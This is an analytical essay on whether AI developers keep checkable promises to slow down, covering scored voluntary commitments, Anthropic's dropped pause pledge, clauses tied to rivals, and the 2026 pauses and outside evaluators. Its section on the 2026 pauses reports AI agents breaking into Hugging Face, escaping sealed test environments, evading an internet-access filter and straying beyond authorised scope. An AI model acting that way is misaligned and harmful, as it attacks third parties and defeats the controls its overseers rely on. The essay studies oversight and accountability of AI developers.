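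Inspectors also need some freedom to decide where to look. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a second Gujarat experiment, in which the regulator doubled its inspections of some factories but had to assign the additional visits at random. Compliance barely improved. The paper estimates that inspections the regulator targeted itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, because its staff had some idea which factories polluted most. An AI inspector who hears a rumour about an undeclared data centre should likewise be free to go there first. Some random visits would still be useful, because they would reach companies that a captured inspector preferred to leave alone.

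## Have AI developers kept promises that outsiders could check?

No AI developer has yet worked under an overseer that could punish it for breaking a promise to slow down. The closest test is how developers have treated the public promises they have made since 2023, most of which carried no penalty. A kept promise proves little if the company had nothing to gain by breaking it or if no outsider could have noticed a breach.

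### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test models for dangerous abilities, report what the models could and couldn't do, reward outsiders who found flaws, and protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. None of the commitments limited how fast a company could develop AI.

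Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence published by each company itself by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, giving 480 pairs of scores. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

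OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). IBM scored 53, Nvidia and Salesforce 50, and Cohere 43. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI each scored 37, and Apple came last with 13. The average was 53. Scores differed even more between promises:

| Promise | Average score | Can the public see for itself? |
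|---|---|---|
| **Report what models can do** | 100% | Yes |
| **Help people identify AI-made images and audio** | 92% | Largely |
| **Reward outsiders who report flaws** | 34% | Yes |
| **Protect model weights** | 17% | No |
| **Share safety information with governments** | 13% | No |

The paper also gives 22.9 per cent for protecting model weights, but only 17 per cent is consistent with its scores for individual companies. The 92 per cent is inflated because companies that make no images or audio got full marks. The average among the eight that do was 84 per cent.

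The companies did worst on the promises that the public can't check. This is partly due to the scoring method, which gives zero to a company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it. Half the companies also scored zero on rewarding people who report flaws. Those zeros are more informative, because such a scheme works only if people know about it, so a company has no reason to keep it secret. Reporting what a model can do is close to advertising, and OpenAI earned that point but missed the one for reporting its models' limitations. Self-interest seems to explain which promises companies kept at least as well as ease of checking does.

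The scores can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. The study does not measure what the companies would have done without the commitments. The seven original signatories averaged 69 per cent and the eight that joined in September averaged 45 per cent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better.

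In 2023, leading developers also made a promise that an outside body could check, pledging to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models. By June 2024, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done so, according to Haven's *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (2024). OpenAI had shared models after launching them, but it was unclear whether it had shared any beforehand. The institute must have known, but the public and presumably OpenAI's rivals did not, so the check did little to reassure them.

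At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made the promise closest to restraint. They agreed to publish safety frameworks and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below a threshold. Wang and colleagues didn't score the Seoul commitments, and the important one, to hold back a model that is too risky, would be very hard to score. Anyone can see whether a company has published a framework, but each company sets its own threshold and tests its own models. If a company never holds back a model, outsiders can't easily tell whether its models are safe, its threshold is lenient, or it has broken its promise.

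### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had made a similar promise eight months before Seoul, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. According to the central clause, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outpaces its ability to comply with the safeguards.

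This was a real promise of restraint, with a stated condition. Outsiders could check whether the promise was still in the document, but because Anthropic wrote the levels, tested its own models and judged whether its safeguards were adequate, they would have struggled to prove that a pause was due.

According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the commitment to pause on 24 February 2026. It also turned some planned safeguards, including a demanding security standard, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place, and it promised regular Risk Reports on the overall danger from its models and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of detailed but non-binding goals.

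Anthropic cited competition from rivals as its reason for narrowing its safety pledge. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, it argued, "that could result in a world that is less safe", because the least careful developers would set the pace (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). In a statement to Business Insider, the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

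This is the fear motive from the two-developer game. Anthropic goes further and claims that pausing alone could harm everyone. That doesn't follow from competition alone. In Li Gan's model, a developer that nearly stops while two equally careful rivals carry on still lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 57 per cent. A lone pause makes the world more dangerous only if the others are much less careful, or if the developer that stops loses influence it would have used well. Anthropic's argument relies on both conditions. It may be right, but a company in a race would also like to believe that both hold.

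Supporters of the change can point to a defence that predates it. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared such commitments to the first release of a product, which a company puts out early and keeps improving. On this view, critics should ask how often a company revises its policy and whether it resolves the open questions, rather than dwell on the policy's lack of rigour. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, had a good point about safety practices, since nobody knew in 2023 which safeguards models would need three years later. Anthropic has certainly revised its policy often. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions, five of them between February and July 2026.

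A rival can't rely on a promise that its maker feels free to revise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who described the change as a move away from tying the company "to the mast". Schelling advised anyone who wanted others to believe a commitment to tie their own hands. Anthropic could reasonably decide that flexibility was worth more, but that choice made its restraint less believable. GovAI's first reaction to the update was "rather negative".

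The new policy gives outsiders more to examine because it provides for outside reviewers of the Risk Reports. This may help rivals judge how dangerous Anthropic's models are, but they have less to go on than before in judging whether Anthropic will stop. Nobody could enforce the old clause, but it at least tied the pause to a written set of safeguards. Amodei's statement in November that the company "would stop" if it lost faith in safe AI doesn't restore that link.

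Dropping the pledge broke no law, and Anthropic paid no fine. Any penalty had to come from customers, staff or investors, and it doesn't seem to have been heavy. Nine months later, the company made a record-breaking debut on the Nasdaq, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. A rival would have found little sign here that the public punishes such changes, though the shares might have sold for even more if Anthropic had kept its promise.

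### Promises with a clause about rivals

Anthropic's commitment had an exception even before version 3.0. The October 2024 version of its policy said Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. In that case, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

OpenAI added a similar clause to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. If a rival released a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own. It would first have to confirm that the rival had done so, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind made a looser statement in its February 2025 framework, saying only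 that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

OpenAI's last condition, that its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's, could keep companies from repeatedly lowering their safeguards in response to each other. Suppose that safeguards run from 0 to 10, that OpenAI is at 8, and that a careless rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 5. OpenAI could go down to 6 but not to 4. If the rival had the same clause, it couldn't respond by going lower, because its safeguards would already be weaker than OpenAI's. If the clause merely allowed each company to do what others do, the two could follow each other down to zero.

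Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy also has a clause that can strengthen its safeguards. GovAI reports that Anthropic will match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective than its own and similarly expensive. This is useful for inexpensive safeguards, but a delay in training is valuable because it is expensive.

All these clauses make a company's restraint conditional on its rivals' restraint, so applying them requires knowing what the rivals have done. At present, each company judges that for itself. A company that wanted to relax its safeguards could judge its competitors pessimistically, and no outsider has enough access to correct it. An overseer that reported on all the companies in the same terms would make the conditions much harder to abuse.

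### Who decided on the pauses of 2026?

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its newest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had also got into outside organisations' systems from test environments meant to be sealed off. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

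In September, an OpenAI agent got past a filter on its internet access during training. The company stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government sites. Days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

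Anthropic's largest act of restraint came in November, when it postponed pretraining its next model until January. It also delayed full internal use of one advanced model and paused the general release of new ones. Anthropic made all these decisions itself.

| Act of restraint | What prompted it | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI pauses some training (August)** | The Hugging Face attack | Little beyond its own statements |
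| **Anthropic pauses risky training and tests (August)** | Intrusions by its own models | Little beyond its own statements |
| **OpenAI pauses its most capable models (September)** | An agent that evaded a filter | Little beyond its own statements |
| **OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September)** | Results of internal tests | That customers can't use it, but not whether staff do |
| **Anthropic postpones pretraining (November)** | No incident, according to Anthropic | Little, until a new model appears |

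The first three pauses are weak evidence that oversight produces restraint, because a company whose own systems have just attacked somebody has good reason to switch them off whether or not anybody is watching. Outsiders may still have had some influence. Hugging Face, which was a victim rather than an overseer, disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret.

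The companies could have ended any of these pauses early and risked little more than embarrassment, and only if someone found out. No regulator had ordered the pauses, and the companies had put down no deposits that they could lose. Anthropic's position changed slightly when it listed its shares in November, because shareholders may now be able to sue if it misleads them about a delay, but this wouldn't stop it from openly ending one.

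The November delay is better evidence than the earlier pauses because it was expensive and Anthropic says no incident forced it. The company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems, according to The Straits Times. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company plans to wait longer if the improvements aren't good enough by January.

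Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay, so investors didn't obviously object. But the rise is weak evidence of what they thought of the delay, because the same essay described how quickly Anthropic was replacing other companies' software with its own, and shares in several software makers fell.

Critics think the sacrifice is far too small. Olle Häggström ridicules the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to improve the next one (Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). If the decisive stretch of self-improvement took six more generations of Claude, as he supposes it might, the waits would delay it by at most 84 days, and by less if the company's older models kept the research going in the meantime. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days per model, so Anthropic's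 wait is roughly a fifth of what he thinks every developer should observe. Gan's model predicts this kind of gap between what a developer does alone and what it would accept under a common rule.

### Did rivals slow down too?

The little available evidence suggests that AI developers have not kept promises that outsiders could check. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*, an article hostile to Amodei's proposals. Google had probably trained the models well before releasing them, so the releases show that it kept competing for customers but don't show that it kept its research at full speed.

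OpenAI's complaint that its September pause did real harm to its competitive position suggests that it stopped alone. The pause should have done little harm if its rivals had slowed as much as it did. However, OpenAI has an interest in making the harm sound large.

Not everyone who endorsed slowing down meant the same thing. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect the public from misuse of the new models, but it wouldn't reassure a rival worried about falling behind, because the rival could no longer see how far behind it was.

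### "Employee-like access"

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down, the Hugging Face attack and the growing use of AI to build the next generation of AI. He proposed three steps: each developer would host outside evaluators and give them the same access as employees, developers in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei called it the key step for making any promise about pace verifiable, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

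Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them. Karpf is right about punishment, but Amodei didn't present evaluators as a substitute for law. He wrote in his essay that the most effective method was to regulate all the leading American developers, including unwilling ones, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. He wanted voluntary standards in the meantime because laws take time.

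Within hours, Altman promised that OpenAI would offer employee-like access too. This was a form of reciprocity, but the promise was easy to make and didn't require either company to slow down. The two companies' conduct since then is a better test of it.

Six days after the essay, Anthropic named its first evaluator, Faculty, an Accenture business. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises access "comparable to an employee's" but says many details remain open. Accenture is a questionable choice for an independent evaluator because it already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, also agreed in October to assess Anthropic. In November it published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice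 as fast with help from AI.

METR's report is the most encouraging item in the record. It covered speed, which most safety audits leave out, and gave rivals information they would very much want. Anthropic announced its delay later the same month, but METR's findings may not have led to it. Pretraining had been due to start in November, so the company may well have decided to postpone it before METR published anything.

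OpenAI took two months to announce its evaluators, and their access falls well short of Altman's promise. METR had proposed in October that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI's contracts allow much less. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees (via Boise State Public Radio). thezvi notes that OpenAI presented the pilots as part of its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge.

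The arrangement may still improve. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow their six-week pilot with a longer one in early 2027 that would give broader access. They included this plan in the original announcement, so it wasn't a response to the criticism.

Outsiders were able to spot the shortfall within a day because the pledge contained a phrase with a fairly clear meaning and because OpenAI and the assessors published their terms. An Apollo assessor, unlike an employee, needs permission to message OpenAI staff. If Altman had promised only "meaningful access", critics would have had much less to compare those terms against. But OpenAI faced no visible penalty beyond bad publicity, and it went ahead on its own terms. California's lawsuit that week was about OpenAI's loss of control over its agents, not the broken promise.

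Even with generous access, outside investigators need enough time and staff. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack spent a total of six days at OpenAI, Mother Jones reports. It had so much material to read that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. A rival should put less trust in a report that found no problems after six days of work than in one that found none after six months.

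### What would be a stronger test?

None of these promises carried a large enough penalty for researchers to test whether penalties make developers keep their word. Researchers would learn much more by comparing the same companies before and after a legal duty takes effect. New York's RAISE Act, for example, will bind large developers from January 2027. If developers that were late with similar voluntary promises start publishing safety plans on time, while companies outside the law remain late, the law is the likely reason.

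Researchers would have to begin such a study before the law takes effect and choose its measures carefully. A duty to report incidents will raise the number reported even if companies become safer. Companies may also change their conduct once they know the law is coming, which would make its effect look smaller than it is.

OpenAI made 20 concessions to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in return for permission to change its corporate structure. Comparing these concessions with Altman's pledge on evaluators could show whether OpenAI takes promises more seriously when it makes them to outsiders with legal powers. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), the most important concession obliges the new company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety and security. Nobody can observe what a director considers, so concessions that require a document,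 a meeting or a notice would make a fairer comparison.

The summer's export control order against Anthropic shows that legal power can restrain a company, at least briefly. But the order did not enforce any promise Anthropic had made, and it applied to the use of finished models, not to the pace of research.

Amodei's proposed waiting period would allow the cleanest test of restraint itself, because inspectors could read from a company's records how many days passed between the end of a model's training and its first use in research on more capable models. Anthropic says it now waits at least 14 days, and other developers could be asked for their figures. If Congress set a minimum of 60 days, researchers could see whether every company moved to 60 or only the inspected ones did, and whether Anthropic had really been waiting at least 14 days before the law required more.
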